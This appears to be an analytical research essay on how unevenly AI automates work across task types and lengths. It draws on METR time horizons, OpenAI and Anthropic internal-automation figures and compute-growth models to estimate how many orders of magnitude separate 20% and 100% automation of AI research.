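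Mertens and colleagues don't make this calculation, and it treats tasks as differing only in length. But it shows that a rising tide in success rates can produce a crashing wave in automation. To find out which case is closer to the truth, researchers could give the same model the same task many times and see whether it fails every time or only sometimes. In their study, each model answered an example only once.

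Across 22 groups of occupations, average success ranged only from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, which suggests that no large area of office work is drastically harder than the rest. But the researchers had already removed tasks for which GPT-4 judged a language model to be of little use, as well as anything that required opening files, using software or talking to people over several rounds. Those exclusions probably removed many of the hardest tasks, so the study provides evidence about the middle of the automation curve but almost none about its tail.

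The flat curve also conflicts with any model in which task length alone determines what AI can do. Tadepalli assumes, in calculating the tail in AI research, that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. In the worker ratings, the fitted success rate for the best models in mid-2024 was 67% on six-minute tasks and 44% on five-day tasks. With a sharp threshold between those lengths, the rates would be 100% and zero. At least in this sample, something other than length accounts for most of the successes and failures.

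Another result casts doubt on using effective compute as a single scale. Newer models outperformed older ones by about the same amount on tasks of every length, while larger models outperformed smaller ones mostly on short tasks and only modestly on long ones. In Davidson's model, a tenfold increase in computing power has the same effect as a tenfold improvement in algorithms. If computing power and algorithms help with different tasks, the order in which AI masters tasks and the distance between milestones depend partly on how developers divide their efforts between the two.

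### Spread within software and AI research

Records of real work in AI companies fit METR's steep curve better than the flat one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own, complete the tasks its researchers give them without human help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

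In October, doubling the length of a task reduced success from 46% to 35%. With the coefficient from METR's tasks, success would have fallen to 38%, and with the one from the worker ratings, only to 44%. Length therefore seems to matter when AI has to carry out the work and not just describe the result. This also explains why Tadepalli's assumption may be more reasonable for AI research than for the wider economy.

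Success depends more on the kind of work than on the length of the task. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. At the pace of improvement on two-to-four-hour tasks, the agents would need about 16 months to go from 25% to 79%, but only about three months to do as well on four-to-eight-hour tasks as they now do on two-to-four-hour tasks. Monitoring tasks may also be shorter, but length alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

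EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise in these figures doesn't measure capability alone. AI has improved by more than the rise indicates if researchers now delegate harder work, and by less if they have learned to assign tasks that agents are good at.

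Some research tasks hardly appear in the data. In an earlier report, from September, OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks and found that high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of it. People set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a model. Nobody can calculate a success rate for tasks that researchers don't delegate. Those tasks are probably among the hardest, so the true spread is probably wider than the measured range of 25% to 79%.

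One reason for the differences is how easily AI can check its own work. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, covers software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check and don't need many new ideas, such as writing a replacement for an existing program. It estimates that AI's 50% time horizon on these tasks in early 2026 was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. The author had expected a factor of about four.

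An AI can write tests for such a program and then keep changing the code until it passes. Poor decisions along the way do little harm because the tests reveal them. Developers can also train AI on these tasks more easily, since a computer can score each attempt. The size of the projects may matter too, because people can break a large, well-specified program into many small pieces that an AI can work on separately.

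One person tried an AI setup on two software projects that would take a person between three and thirty years, and it did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on them. On a difficult AI research task, a similar setup made between a few days' and just over a week's worth of progress. It was poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to investigate, and it spent most of its time on small adjustments. These are one person's judgements about a handful of projects, but the difference between the software projects and the research task is large.

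Redwood Research estimates that the time horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies is a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks. METR has also measured horizons in other fields. Epoch AI notes that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, in which AI operates a screen by looking and clicking. At that ratio, a five-hour horizon would shrink to between three and eight minutes.

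Such ratios are easier to interpret as delays. The table below shows how long AI would take to catch up in the weaker area if all horizons doubled every 131 days, METR's average doubling time since 2023.

| Stronger area | Weaker area | Ratio of time horizons | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily checked software | METR's tasks | 20 | 1.6 |
| METR's tasks | Random tasks in AI companies | 2–3 | 0.4–0.6 |
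| METR's tasks | Visual computer use | 40–100 | 1.9–2.4 |

Adding the first and last rows gives a delay of about three and a half to four years between easily checked software and visual computer use. Effective compute grows by slightly more than one order of magnitude a year, so this delay corresponds to roughly four orders of magnitude. That matches Davidson's central estimate, but mostly by coincidence, because Davidson estimates the distance between 20% and 100% automation rather than between two kinds of task. Still, the result suggests that a spread of several orders of magnitude is realistic even among tasks that people can do at an ordinary computer.

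The pace is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the horizon for visual computer use doubles only about twice a year, which would extend the last delay to around three years. Redwood Research thinks progress on easily checked software is accelerating, because an AI that can notice and fix its own mistakes can keep going almost indefinitely. That would widen the ratio without necessarily delaying full automation, because once AI can do every easily checked project that people are paid for, a longer horizon on such projects no longer raises the automated share.

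Epoch AI's attempts to automate its own work show the same unevenness on a small scale. In February 2026, a staff member gave AI three tasks. The first was to rebuild the interactive website for the *GATE* model, which would take a person several days. The AI quickly produced a working site, but many of the site's predictions were wrong. The second was to write an article about a survey, and the result had so many small errors that the staff member preferred to start again. The third was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, a tedious job that takes a person about two hours. One AI struggled to copy the text at all, and another made up the footnotes.

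The writer guessed that AI would have an even chance of doing the website task by late 2027, the copying by mid-2028, and the article by around the end of 2028. If so, AI would become able to do three tasks that need very different abilities within about a year and a half. However, he hadn't tried to pick the hardest parts of his job, and he expected to move on to other work when AI took these over.

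### A rough estimate of the gap

OpenAI's success rates can provide a crude estimate of the gap if we treat them, for the moment, as automated shares. On two-to-four-hour tasks, the rate rose by 23 percentage points in seven months. If it kept rising in a straight line, the 80 points from 20% to 100% would take

(80 ÷ 23) × 7 months ≈ 24 months

If effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, the two milestones would be about two orders of magnitude apart, half of Davidson's central estimate. The estimate based on the four-to-eight-hour tasks, which gained 22 points, is almost the same.

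The result is proportional to the growth rate of effective compute, which is uncertain. The 2025 update to Davidson's model used 12-fold growth a year, or 1.1 orders of magnitude, and the estimates Tadepalli cites come to 1.2. These rates raise the gap to 2.2 and 2.4 orders of magnitude, respectively. Both mostly reflect the years before 2026, and the pace of progress can change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the top score on its index of benchmark results grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, and that the change came in April 2024.

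There are signs of another acceleration in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses data that OpenAI published on how well its models predict text from its own codebase after pretraining but before any further training. The prediction error, measured on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

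If each order of magnitude of effective compute always reduced the error by the same amount, effective compute would now be growing by about seven orders a year, and the gap would be 14 orders. That can't be literally right, since it would mean a ten-million-fold increase in one year. Models might also have become better at predicting OpenAI's code for reasons that don't carry over to other work. But growth of two orders a year is conceivable, and it would put the gap back at about four. An estimate of two orders for the gap is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

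The straight line is another weak point, because success rates usually follow an S-shaped curve that flattens as it approaches 100%. If the log-odds of success kept rising as fast as they did between March and October, going from 20% to 90% would still take about two years, but going from 90% to 99% would take another 16 months. At one order of magnitude a year, going from 20% to 99% would therefore take 3.3 orders of magnitude instead of two.

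A more basic problem is that the success rate covers only the tasks people give to AI, so it doesn't measure the share of all work that AI has automated. If researchers delegated half of their work and AI completed 46% of that half, AI would be doing 23% of the total. If they then delegated everything and the success rate stayed at 46%, the automated share would double.

Success at a task also doesn't mean a firm can do without the person. An agent that fails more than half the time needs someone to check every result. Even among the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September data, more than half had needed at least one human intervention. (The November figures count only successes without such help.) Each success also counts equally, whatever the task is worth.

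Work that passes a test may still not be usable. METR (2025) gave early-2025 AI agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The agents often wrote working code that the projects couldn't easily use as it was, because it lacked tests, broke formatting rules or was of poor quality. Later models do better, but AI can still get credit under automatic scoring for work that a person would have to finish.

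Anthropic's figures come closer to measuring the share of work that is automated. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish the share of their AI research and development that AI performs, and Favaro and Wright (2026) divide this research into 378 categories of task.

Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that AI leads 26% of Anthropic's research. That share rose by 25 points in the five months from March to August, and at that pace it would take 16 months to go from 20% to 100%. At 1 to 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, the gap would be only 1.3 to 1.6 orders of magnitude, even narrower than the estimate from OpenAI's success rates. But a person still supervises the work that AI leads, so 100% on this measure would fall short of full automation. The estimate also assumes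 that the remaining three-quarters of the work is no harder to hand over than the first quarter, although companies have good reason to hand over the easiest work first.
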